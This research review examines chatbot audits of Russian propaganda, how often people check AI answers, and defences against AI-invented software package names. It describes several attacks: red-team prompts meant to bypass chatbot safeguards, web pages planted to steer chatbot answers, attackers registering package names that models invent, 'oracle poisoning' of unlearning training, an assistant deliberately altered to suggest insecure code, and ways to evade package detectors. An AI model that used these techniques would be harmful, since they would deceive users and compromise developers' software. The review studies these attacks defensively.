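NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 34% of 450 answers, debunked them in 48% and gave no useful response in 18%, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard also wrote that the network's 3.6 million articles were "now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", but an estimate of published articles and a test of 15 claims can't show that.

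Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test about seven weeks later, on 22 April 2025, and got a very different result. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each one four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. The researchers attributed the chatbots' references to Pravda mainly to data voids, subjects with few reliable pages, and found little evidence of grooming.

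Wording could explain much of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues asked only whether something was true. NewsGuard tested each claim with three prompts: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request meant to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for bypassing the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard did not publish separate results for each type of prompt, but if its neutral questions also produced false answers 5% of the time, the other two types would need to average only about 48% to produce the overall figure.

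NewsGuard also scored more strictly, counting an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious. Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim.

Results also vary by chatbot. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, compared with about 2% for the other three combined. NewsGuard tested six further products but did not report each one's results.

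The questions also differed in difficulty. Three of the 13 questions Alyukov and colleagues asked were about broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked. Another five came from NewsGuard's report, which had already publicly refuted the claims in them, so a chatbot that searched the web might have found the refutation. Language probably explains little of the difference in results, since Alyukov and colleagues asked in English and the questions NewsGuard quotes are also in English.

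A later test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, supports both points about wording and language. For *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Sources linked to the Russian state appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to requests for evidence supporting a fixed opinion. Language made less difference. Such sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each in French and German.

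### Citing, repeating and refuting

A chatbot can cite a propaganda site, repeat its claim, or cite the site while refuting the claim. Reports often count these outcomes together, although the last may help the reader. In NewsGuard's audit, 56 answers linked to false stories on Pravda sites, but about 151 repeated a false claim. At least 95 of the answers that repeated a claim therefore had no link to the network, partly because two of the ten chatbots don't cite sources. The claims also circulated on Russian state media and elsewhere, so the audit can't show that Pravda caused the repetition.

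The separation between citing Pravda and supporting false claims is even clearer in the other study, by Alyukov and colleagues. They found links to Pravda in 34 answers, only four of which used them to support a false claim. Gemini never cited Pravda, yet it gave two thirds of the answers that supported false claims. The data-void explanation, which Alyukov and colleagues tested on citations, therefore does not explain most of the false answers in their study.

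Citing a site without supporting its claim can also do harm. An appendix, Alyukov and colleagues' *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), sorts the other 30 answers by how they presented the claim. Ten described "conflicting reports", which presents a fabricated story as one side of a dispute. Only one noted that Pravda itself was known for disinformation.

In 2026, the British think tank Demos tested five models for this kind of omission in English, German and French. It used 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation that poses as a human rights group. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6% of responses endorsed the group's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated its reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject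 without revealing that the source was sanctioned, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. OpenAI objected that the tested model had since been retired and had never been the public ChatGPT.

The highest rate comes from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which chose questions for which it had found little or no mainstream coverage. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated a contested or false claim in about 70% of 128 answers. Many of these answers named the source and added a warning. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, or roughly 34% of all its answers. Claude did so in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or roughly 20% of all its answers.

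By contrast, chatbots did fairly well when NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR tested six of them in July 2026 on recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran. Half of the 30 questions were neutral, and half assumed that the claim was true. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time.

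| Test | Answers | Cited a source of the kind studied | Repeated or failed to refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 450 | 12% (Pravda) | 34%, including some with a warning |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 416 | 8% (Pravda) | 5% supported it |
| Maristany de las Casas, 2025 | 300 | 18% (any source linked to the Russian state) | Not measured |
| Demos, from Nilsson-Julien, 2026 | 3,000 | Not reported | 17% endorsed it or treated it as legitimate |
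| NPR, 2026 | 180 | Similar to search engines | About 25%, including muddled answers |
| GDI, 2026 | 256 | Not comparable | About 70%, many with a warning |

The total for Demos comes from InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). The percentages don't form a trend, because each test used different claims, models and scoring rules.

The Pravda network may matter less than its fame suggests. Only two of the links that Maristany de las Casas found came from it, and the rest of the Russian material came from outlets such as RT and Sputnik. The EU has banned both, yet most chatbots still give users access to sanctioned Russian outlets, according to a Reporters Without Borders investigation described in The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). That finding doesn't show how often the chatbots repeat those outlets' claims.

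### Volume or voids

If chatbots repeat propaganda because there is so much of it, false claims should appear in answers about popular subjects as well as obscure ones, and should become more common as the network publishes more. If data voids are the cause, false claims should appear mostly in answers to obscure questions, and new reliable pages on those subjects should reduce them.

The pattern of citations suggests that AI answers cite propaganda more often when reliable sources are scarce. Alyukov and colleagues' three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, produced no links to Pravda. All 34 links came from narrow questions, such as one about American biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

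This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the chatbots mostly repeated themselves. The 34 links came from five questions, with only one chatbot producing links for each, and on three of those questions Copilot cited Pravda in all eight attempts. Half of the ten narrow questions produced no links. If the five questions with links had been picked at random from the 13, they would have included none of the three broad ones about one time in five.

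Later tests are consistent with this. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, Russian outlets blamed Ukraine. When NPR asked six chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it, all six rejected the premise. When GDI asked whether Russia had taken the little-known village of Volnoye, Mistral said it had, though its answers over eight attempts ranged from stating this as fact to saying there was no evidence for it. But GDI asked no matching questions about well-covered subjects, so its 70% figure alone can't show how much worse the problem is when reliable sources are scarce.

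Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, provides the most direct support. NPR reports that his working paper found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once the articles enter the training data, which fits the prediction that good new pages help. A stronger test, which none of these studies ran, would be to publish fact-checks for a random half of a set of obscure false claims and then ask chatbots about all of them.

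The volume of propaganda still matters when few other sources compete with it. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. The researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. A government can dominate coverage of even the most popular subjects in such a country's language. Together, the results suggest that propaganda's influence depends on its share of the relevant pages.

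Data voids and deliberate grooming are compatible explanations, since data voids describe when the tactic works and grooming describes why someone uses it. Alyukov and colleagues argue that an operator trying to exploit voids would concentrate on niche subjects, whereas Pravda republishes almost everything. But a network that republishes everything will fill some voids without targeting them. NewsGuard's own co-chief executive, Crovitz, also blamed data voids in *'Data Voids' Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*.

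A chatbot's good answers about the war in general are poor evidence that it will be right about a particular village.

### Has the propaganda reached training data?

The 2025 audits tested mainly what chatbots found when they searched, so they provided little evidence about whether models had learned from Pravda in training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held only 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The chatbots in the 2025 audits therefore had little chance to learn from that site through this archive.

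DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, had memorized older propaganda by giving it the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it could continue the text. The model reproduced an RT article about supposed American biolabs in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl, a web archive, had saved that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Developers filter such archives and remove duplicates before training, so a model won't necessarily learn a site's pages even if many were archived.

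A model that can continue an article from its first sentence also may not repeat the article's claim to someone who asks about it. DFRLab could not run the test on Pravda's articles, because most of them appeared after Llama's training data ended in December 2023. DFRLab's prediction that Pravda's growing presence will "almost certainly" skew future answers is therefore untested.

A benchmark from the Institute of the Estonian Language comes closer to measuring what newer models have learned. It tested 60 models on 75 questions in three languages, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) explains that the models had no web search. Anthropic's Claude models took six of the top ten places. The judge was also a Claude model, which might favour other Claude models, although disinformation experts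 validated its scoring. The ranking shows large differences between models, but it doesn't show whether any of them learned from Pravda.

### Did anyone believe it?

None of these audits measured readers' beliefs. Researchers wrote the questions, often starting from claims they knew to be false, and nobody has published how often ordinary users ask similar questions. Google told NPR that such queries are "rare". Alyukov and colleagues also think people seldom see this material, because a user would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards would have to fail.

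The effect also depends on what people would otherwise have read. In NPR's test, the first page of ordinary search results left a false claim wholly unchallenged more often than chatbots did, but less often than the AI summaries above search results. Someone who switches from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore see less unchallenged propaganda, while someone who reads only the summary may see more.

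To find out whether beliefs change, researchers would have to show people real chatbot answers and compare their views with those of people who saw ordinary search results or nothing. The details of an answer could matter a lot. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. It did not add until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

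## Whether people check what a model tells them

Invented package names and planted pages help an attacker only if enough people act on an answer without checking it adequately. Researchers often assume that people do this. *Secure or Suspect?*, for example, assumes a user who "blindly trusts" the model and runs whatever command it writes.

Records of ordinary browsing give some support to this assumption. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing data from March 2025 for 900 US adults who had agreed to be tracked. When a page of Google results included an AI summary, participants clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without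 one.

These differences don't prove that summaries discourage clicking. Google shows summaries more often for questions and long searches, and a sentence or two may answer many of those. The 1% is also only an indirect measure of checking, because people can check an answer by searching again or typing in a company's address, and they also click links to read more. Pew counted only the first three links in each summary, and it collected the summaries by repeating the searches in April, when some may have changed. Still, the figure suggests that people rarely see the page behind a summary, where they might notice that an airline's phone number came from a hacked university site.

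People describe themselves as more careful than this. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 US AI users. Only 39 said they never verified a chatbot's answers and 14 said they always did, which leaves about 95% who sometimes did. They mostly looked for information elsewhere or inspected the sources.

People who sometimes check a model's answers may still leave most of them unchecked. In an experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 197 people saw answers with citations. About 42% of them checked at least one citation, but the group checked only 9.8% of the 1,976 answers. This measure is generous, because holding the mouse over a citation to see its web address counted as checking.

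People may check only the answers that matter. Warren and colleagues found that participants were sceptical of medical answers however the chatbot presented them. Someone who asks about a medicine knows that a mistake could be serious, but the risk in a suggested software package or customer-service number is less obvious.

### How developers check

Developers who distrust AI-written code don't always check it. Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers for a 2026 report. It found that 96% did not fully trust AI-written code, but only 48% always verified it before committing it to a project. One reason may be that it takes more effort to review than a colleague's code, as 38% said it did. Even the 48% may not look up the packages the code uses. A developer might count running the program successfully as verification, but a malicious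 package can pass that test.

No published study seems to measure how often developers look up a package suggested by a model before installing it. Before AI assistants, developers generally had no clear rationale for choosing a library (a collection of reusable code) and took one that met their immediate need, according to earlier research summarised in *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025). When AI assistants installed software themselves in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026), they first opened a signature or similar record of the package's origin in only 9 of 1,920 trials.

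Developers appear to know more about security than they apply at work. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional software engineers and then watched them do security-related tasks with an AI assistant. None of them mentioned security requirements in their first request, even those who had just explained the relevant dangers in the interview. They tended to think about security only when reviewing the finished code, and by then they were often short of time. They also trusted routine code and security-critical code about equally, which is the opposite of the specific trust that Lee and See recommended.

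Some of the engineers had invented useful habits, such as restricting what an agent could do or asking the assistant whether any security problems remained. We can't tell from this study how common these habits are, because the sample was small and the researchers found some participants through other participants.

Developers also overlook security problems without AI. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports on 44 professional developers who did programming tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. None of them wrote fully secure code either way. The researchers had told them that their code would be evaluated for security, yet only a few explicitly considered it while using Copilot, and many didn't realise that their finished code was insecure. *Insecure by design?*, by Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, cites interviews from 2024 in which developers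 overestimated their ability to catch mistakes in AI output.

### Citations and stated confidence

Citations could help people check an answer, but they can also make checking feel unnecessary. To measure how citations affect trust, Ding and colleagues had 303 people in March 2024 ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, while others saw one or five. The citations were either relevant to the answer or taken from other people's questions.

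Participants trusted answers with citations more, and one citation worked as well as five. The detailed results give less support to the claim in the paper's summary that even random citations increased trust. People trusted answers with random citations significantly less than answers with relevant ones. When they had checked a random citation, their average rating was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could be due to chance. People who check may have been suspicious to begin with, so this comparison can't show how much checking lowered their trust. The analysis of one citation against five also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten of them, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

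The finding about relevant citations matters more for planted pages, because a page that a scammer writes to support a false answer will be relevant. In this experiment, the researchers added even the relevant citations after the chatbot had written its answers, by searching Google for pages related to each answer and attaching the top results. Participants therefore gave extra trust to pages that the chatbot had not used as sources and that merely appeared to support its answers.

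Another option is to show how confident the system is. Warren and colleagues tested this with 5,151 people, who saw correct or incorrect answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with a confidence label, a percentage, cautious or confident wording, or information about sources, and others had no indicator. The indicators had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, but it disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right.

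That result may not hold when an attacker is involved, because people may never find out that the answer was wrong. A malicious package can do the job the developer wanted, and the scammer who answered Alex Rivlin's call about a cruise shuttle knew the real prices. Both would make the AI's answer seem right.

People also disagree about what a confidence rating means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, who said "85% confident" might mean the chance that the answer is right, the share of the answer that is accurate, or the share that comes from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

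Even a rating that people understand could mislead them about an attack. Invented package names are often the model's most probable choice, so a rating based on the model's own probabilities could be high for the very names an attacker would register. A rating based on sources could be high for a planted claim if several planted pages agree on it.

Indicators can also lead people to reject good answers. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and highlighting stops people from accepting 20 of those but also makes them reject 5% of the correct ones. They would then lose about 48 correct answers to avoid 20 wrong ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a wrong answer would install malware, but not if it would only waste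 two minutes. Experiments that report only how many wrong answers people accepted omit how many correct ones they rejected.

### Experiments with planted bad advice

Most of this research concerns accidental model errors, or wrong answers that researchers have written to resemble them. Participants can often catch these errors because the evidence they have is trustworthy. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), some participants judged an AI answer alongside the full text of the genuine article, so a careful reader could find the mistake. That check might fail in a real attack, because the attacker may have written the article.

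Checking a chatbot's answer with another AI system may not help, because the second system may find the same planted page or invent the same package name. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people check a chatbot's answers, let participants use any source they liked and usefully counted AI tools separately from other sources.

Few experiments have shown people planted falsehoods. In one of the closest, *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), Oh, Lee and colleagues gave ten professional developers an AI assistant they had altered to suggest insecure code, and compared them with ten who had no assistant.

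| Security flaw | Accepted from the altered assistant | Flawed code with the assistant, from any cause | Flawed code without an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key that never changes | 90% | 100% | 44% |
| Weak encryption method | 80% | 80% | 11% |
| Unsafe database query | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Unsafe system command | 70% | 70% | 20% |

The assistant clearly led developers to choose weak encryption. Only one of the nine who finished that task without the assistant chose it. But developers without an assistant did just as badly on the database query, so even when developers often accept planted code, their final programs aren't always less secure. Most people in the assistant group skimmed the code and checked only that it worked. Four of the ten people in that group were security specialists, and two of them accepted every planted suggestion.

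Another ten developers used an altered tool that only completed lines they had started to type. They accepted between 30% and 40% of the planted suggestions. Most had first looked for code on the web, so they often knew what they wanted to write and ignored the tool. Consulting a second source seems to have protected them, though nobody had planted anything there.

Warnings help only some people. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, asked 76 freelance developers to write code for storing passwords. Three of the four groups used an assistant that recommended MD5, an old method too weak for this purpose. Warnings, security reminders and official guidelines all raised awareness. But 32% of those who were told the AI's recommendation was insecure still accepted a weak solution, believing it was secure.

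If the four groups were equal in size, that 32% is six people out of 19, which is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 54%. The study also can't show whether the same warning would have deterred people from following good advice, because the assistant's advice was bad. The warning in the study was accurate, but a tool that can't identify malicious packages could only attach a general warning to all packages. Since the great majority are safe, people would probably learn to ignore it.

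In both experiments, the researchers altered the assistant itself. They didn't give participants a false page or a working package that seemed to confirm the advice, so people might do worse against a real attacker. But developers have a stronger reason to check for a malicious package, which can steal their own passwords within seconds, than for insecure code, which mostly harms the people who later use the program.

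### What phishing training achieved

Of the long-studied attacks on people's trust, phishing is the closest to those that exploit trust in AI answers. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed an eight-month trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare provider. The organisation sent each employee a fake phishing email roughly once a month. In four randomly chosen groups, employees who clicked the link saw one of four kinds of training page. In a fifth group, they saw only an error message.

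Training made little difference, with the trained groups' failure rate averaging 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. The wording of the email mattered far more. A message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about a change in vacation policy fooled 30.8%. The mandatory annual security course had no clear effect either, since employees who had just completed it clicked about as often as those who were overdue.

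The effect was small partly because most people got little training. Typically, about 10% of employees clicked on a given email, and only they saw the training page. More than half of the visits to that page lasted less than ten seconds. People who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email, but they may have been more careful to start with.

Small risks also added up in the trial. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, and 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth. That is close to the 57% expected if each employee had an independent 10% chance of clicking every month (1 − 0.9⁸). Someone who checks nine out of ten risky AI answers could likewise eventually be caught by one they didn't check.

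It's hard to say whether training people to check AI answers would work better than training them to spot phishing emails. People have less reason to suspect a tool they chose to ask than an uninvited email, but the advice can be simpler. Looking up a phone number on an airline's own website takes less judgement than deciding whether an email about vacation policy is genuine.

### When ignoring security advice makes sense

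Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore security advice are often making a rational choice. Everyone who follows the advice spends time on it, but it helps only those who would otherwise have become victims. For example, Herley, a Microsoft researcher, estimated that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year and assumed that each victim spent ten hours sorting out the damage, which averages about 2.2 minutes per user per year. If everyone spent a minute a day reading web addresses to avoid phishing, each user would spend 365 minutes a year, 164 times the average lost to phishing. Even if this prevented all phishing, it would save time overall only if it took each user less than 0.4 seconds a day.

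Money didn't change the result much. Herley estimated direct phishing losses at about 33 cents a year per American internet user, and banks usually refunded the losses.

This applies the comparison in the worked example above to a whole population. Herley also describes how attackers adapt to what people check. When experts told people to distrust the numeric web addresses phishers were using, phishers switched to misspelled company names, and later to addresses that contained the real name in the wrong place. Each change made the advice longer. Even someone who learned all the rules could recognise only some bad addresses, and could never be sure an address was good.

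Herley's argument is strong against advice to verify everything a chatbot writes, but weaker against checks that people need only occasionally. A developer who installs one unfamiliar package a week and spends a minute looking it up uses 52 minutes a year. If an attack wastes 10,000 minutes, as in the worked example, and the check always works, checking saves time overall if more than about one in 190 such developers would otherwise be attacked each year. Nobody knows whether attacks are that common, though few of the invented package names in Churilov's study were ever registered. Never checking may therefore save developers time on average, at least for now.

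The main objection is that Herley counts only the harm to the victims themselves, and one person's mistake can harm many others. An employee who falls for a phishing email may expose patients' records. Ho and colleagues note that US healthcare organisations reported more than 725 large data breaches in 2023, covering over 133 million records. Phishing didn't cause all of these, but in an IBM study from the same year it was the largest single source of successful breaches, at 16%. A malicious package can also spread from one developer's computer to everyone who uses the company's software.

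Whether this reverses Herley's conclusion depends on how much harm spreads to other people. With his figures, a daily minute of checking would be worthwhile for society if the people affected by each successful attack together lost more than about 1,640 hours (365 minutes divided by 0.0037). A stolen card number would rarely take up that much time, but a breach of a hospital's records easily could.

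A person who skips the check may be acting rationally. Someone who calls a scammer's number bears most of the loss, so they have good reason to look the number up first. A developer whose mistake mainly harms the company's customers has less reason to spend time checking, even when the checks would save other people far more time than they take.

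## Defences and their published limits

The usual advice about invented package names is to check that a package exists before installing it. This check catches an invented name only until somebody registers it. Until then, installing the name would fail anyway, so the check stops no attack directly. It helps mainly by letting a tool drop the name before anyone copies it into instructions or project files, where it could become dangerous if an attacker later registers it.

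A name can also pass an existence check because someone took it long ago for another purpose. The package for extracting tables from PDF files is called tabula-py. On 2 September 2026, Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up the shorter name "tabula" and found a package by an unrelated author that formats tables as plain text and was last released in November 2012. Three more names that *Names Can Hurt* had listed as suspicious also belonged to old packages. These packages were probably not planted to trap chatbot users, but an existence check would also pass one that was.

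Lookups also raise false alarms. Ember, a JavaScript framework, includes modules that have no entry of their own on npm, so a tool that treats every missing name as invented will flag correct code. Schipper looked up 34 package names from install commands that coding agents had proposed during August. Only Schipper's own unpublished tool was missing. An early version of Schipper's script had mistaken three ordinary words for package names, and all three matched existing packages. One developer's records can't establish an error rate, but they show that a short name can match an existing package by chance, so a match is weak evidence that the name is correct.

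### Training a model against the registry

Registering an invented name can also corrupt a model's training. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, describe adaptive unlearning, which is extra training that makes a finished model less likely to invent package names. It works in a loop:

1. The model writes code for a set of tasks and lists the packages it would use.
2. Software looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's index.
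3. Training makes the model more likely to write the names that exist and less likely to write the others, while keeping the rest of its text close to what it would have written before.
4. When a task stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords the task and the loop continues.

On a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, the method cut the share of package names that were invented from 21.23% to 2.56%, and the average score on coding tests rose slightly. On a 16-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 27.75% to 6.13%, but the coding score also dropped, from 77.4% to 73.2%. Each test prompt was a new rewording of one of the 20 training tasks, so the results don't show how well the method works on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers had chosen those 20 tasks because they produced many invented names.

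If an attacker has already registered a package name that the model invented, the registry lookup labels it as real, and training makes the model more likely to write it. Spracklen and colleagues call this "oracle poisoning", after the term for a source of correct labels, and warn that nothing in the training loop would reveal it. They recommend using a copy of the registry that has been audited for such registrations. An old copy would also leave out recent attacks, but it would teach the model to avoid new legitimate packages.

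Churilov considers the conditions for oracle poisoning rare, since only about 1% of invented names were registered within six months. The damage could still be disproportionate, because training could turn an occasional mistake into a regular one. Attackers also have the most reason to register the names that models already write often.

### Restricting a model to a list

Another approach is to prevent the model from writing any package name that isn't on a list. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for Python. It turns the list into a character-by-character map of all the permitted spellings. The system monitors the model's output and applies the restriction only when the model writes "pip install" in a block of code.

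From then on, the system checks each fragment of text the model could write next and sets its probability to zero if adding it would produce a string that no listed name begins with. The model chooses among the remaining fragments and can end the name only where a listed name ends. For example, after writing "tabula" it can stop or go on to "tabula-py", because PyPI has both.

Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor on five open models from 2023 and 2024. It cut the share of package names that were invented from between 3% and 8% to zero, without changing scores on a standard coding test. On two models, they also compared it with ordinary retraining on correct examples. After retraining, the models invented 2.66% and 10.27% of names, and one model's coding score fell from 72.6% to 45.7%. PackMonitor made answers 7% to 28% slower. The paper gives the delay as 0.05 to 0.3 seconds, but its timings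 for one model, CodeLlama, show an increase of 0.58 seconds.

The count of zero invented names follows from the design, because the study counted a name as invented if it was missing from the same list that the system enforced. The names the model writes instead matter more. A model that can't write an invented name may choose the right package or an unrelated one with a similar spelling, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure how often each happens. CodeLlama named 1,514 packages with the restriction and 1,004 without it, so the restriction may change the model's output more than the coding scores reflect.

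The list in these tests was the whole PyPI index of 706,618 names, including any that attackers had registered. Liu and colleagues recommend refreshing it regularly, which takes little computing. Building the map for about 700,000 names took 4.4 seconds, and the system can reuse it for every answer. But an automatic refresh also adds new malicious packages, so the main work is deciding which names belong on the list. A company can supply its own vetted list, which attackers can't get onto just by registering a name, but someone has to review each new package that a developer wants.

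So far, PackMonitor covers only install commands in chat, not the files where projects list their dependencies or agents that install software themselves. It also needs control over how the model picks each fragment of text. The company running a model has that control, as does anyone running an open model, but customers of a commercial chatbot generally don't.

### Defences that need no retraining

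*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (August 2026) tested seven defences that leave the model unchanged. The researchers gave eight small open models 1,000 tasks in each of four programming languages. The table averages the paper's results for each model to show the percentage of package names that were invented under each of the four defences that did best overall.

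| Method | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22.2% | 23.4% | 35.1% | 38.2% | 29.7% |
| Always pick the most probable fragment | 19.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% | 34.7% | 25.6% |
| Model reviews and revises its own answer | 19.0% | 18.1% | 31.9% | 33.4% | 25.6% |
| Second model fills in where the first is unsure | 18.9% | 18.5% | 33.0% | 35.7% | 26.5% |
| Retrieve matching packages from the registry | 11.5% | 36.1% | 11.7% | 13.3% | 18.1% |

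The other three methods did no better on average than having no defence. One of them, DoLa, compares the predictions of a model's earlier and later layers. It raised the average to 38%, mainly because it worked very badly on the two DeepSeek models.

Retrieval gave the lowest rate in 19 of the 32 combinations of model and language, but it made seven of the eight models worse in JavaScript. The researchers suspect that their index of npm packages or their retrieval settings caused this. A company that tested retrieval only in Python could therefore make its JavaScript developers less safe. Retrieval also doesn't solve the problem of names that attackers have already registered, because it may add an attacker's package to the prompt.

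Rates of invented package names rose sharply when the prompt told the model to use a package that didn't exist, as can happen when an agent follows faulty instructions. For one small Google model, the rate in Python rose from 12% to 77%. Retrieval cut it to 11%, the best result under these conditions. But in Ruby, 64% to 87% of names were still invented with retrieval, depending on the model.

Agents can also look names up as they work. In *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 report for the security company Trend Micro, Park found that coding agents invented roughly half as many names as plain models, and that Cursor with live search and documentation tools invented the fewest. Park ran the agents only on the ten tasks that had caused plain models the most trouble, which probably exaggerates the improvement, because some of those bad results would have been due to chance and would not recur. Some of the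 tasks also named libraries that Park could not find on PyPI, so they were harder than ordinary requests.

### Detectors and false alarms

A detector that checks more than whether a package exists has to assess whether it looks trustworthy. The detector in *Names Can Hurt* looks up each name on PyPI, and a classifier then assesses the names that exist by their spelling and registry details. If it flags a name, the model tries again, and after repeated failures a larger model takes over.

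Of 300 requests, 228 (76%) ended with no flagged names. The larger model resolved only 14 of the 85 requests that reached it, probably because it and the smaller model were both Llama models and tended to invent the same names. A model from another company might do better, but the researchers didn't test one.

The paper also doesn't report an overall rate of false alarms, but its list of flagged names suggests there were many. The detector reads import statements as well as install commands. For example, `import tabula` is correct code for someone who has installed tabula-py, and five other flagged names are correct module names of well-known packages. These six names account for 54 of the 90 flags on packages that exist, so more than half of those flags may have been raised on correct code.

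The detector has a table of such mismatches but uses it only when PyPI has no package by that name. This is deliberate, because otherwise an attacker could register a module name as a package and the detector would use the table to dismiss the warning. Reducing false alarms here could therefore make an attack easier, unless the detector handles import statements and install commands differently.

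The classifier relies mostly on whether PyPI lists any maintainers for a package and whether the package links to GitHub. A simple rule using only these two checks did as well as the full classifier. New legitimate packages may fail the checks for months. An attacker can add a GitHub link in seconds, and the researchers did not test the classifier against attackers who do this.

*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) proposes giving each warning a probability instead of a yes or no. The system starts with a 30% estimate for a recently registered package with no named author, a figure the researchers set by judgement. The estimate falls each time a reviewer clears such a package, and would reach 10% after 20 cleared packages and no confirmed attacks.

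In 1,734 samples of AI-written code, checking these details raised only ten flags beyond those from an ordinary lookup. All ten were for two real packages, and the researchers judged neither to be malicious. Hillah and colleagues therefore recommend sending such packages to a reviewer rather than blocking them automatically.

False alarms are hard to avoid because malicious packages are rare. If one suggested package in 1,000 were malicious, a detector that caught every malicious package but also flagged 2% of the harmless ones would give about 20 false warnings in every 21.

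### Controls outside the model

Some controls protect people whichever model they use, even if models never improve. Registries can block certain names, as PyPI does with its prohibited list and npm does with the placeholders that replace removed malware. PyPI also treats some spelling variants as the same name.

Blocking a fairly short list of invented package names could offer substantial protection, since 104 names made up 42% of all mentions of invented names in Churilov's study. Other models may invent different names, though, and blocking a name also denies it to honest developers. Registries also need to make such names easy to report. Churilov found that npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports and that its support site redirected them to a bug-bounty programme unsuited to academic disclosure.

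Spira and colleagues suggest that platforms make names globally unique. Agents would then no longer have to guess which account owns a GitHub project, but unique names would disrupt the common practice of copying a project under its original name. Unique names also wouldn't stop models from inventing names, since models already invent package names for PyPI, where every name is unique.

Their other main proposal is to change the agent's download tool so that it won't fetch anything until the agent has searched for it. This should be more reliable than leaving the choice to the agent, because small differences in a user's wording changed how often agents searched. A search can still lead the agent to a planted page.

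Some installers, including pnpm for JavaScript, can also enforce a waiting period by refusing any package version less than a set number of days old. A one-week wait would probably have blocked the days-old package that an agent recommended at Softjourn, without relying on an alert engineer. An attacker can forge a project's history on GitHub but can't easily change the upload date that the registry records.

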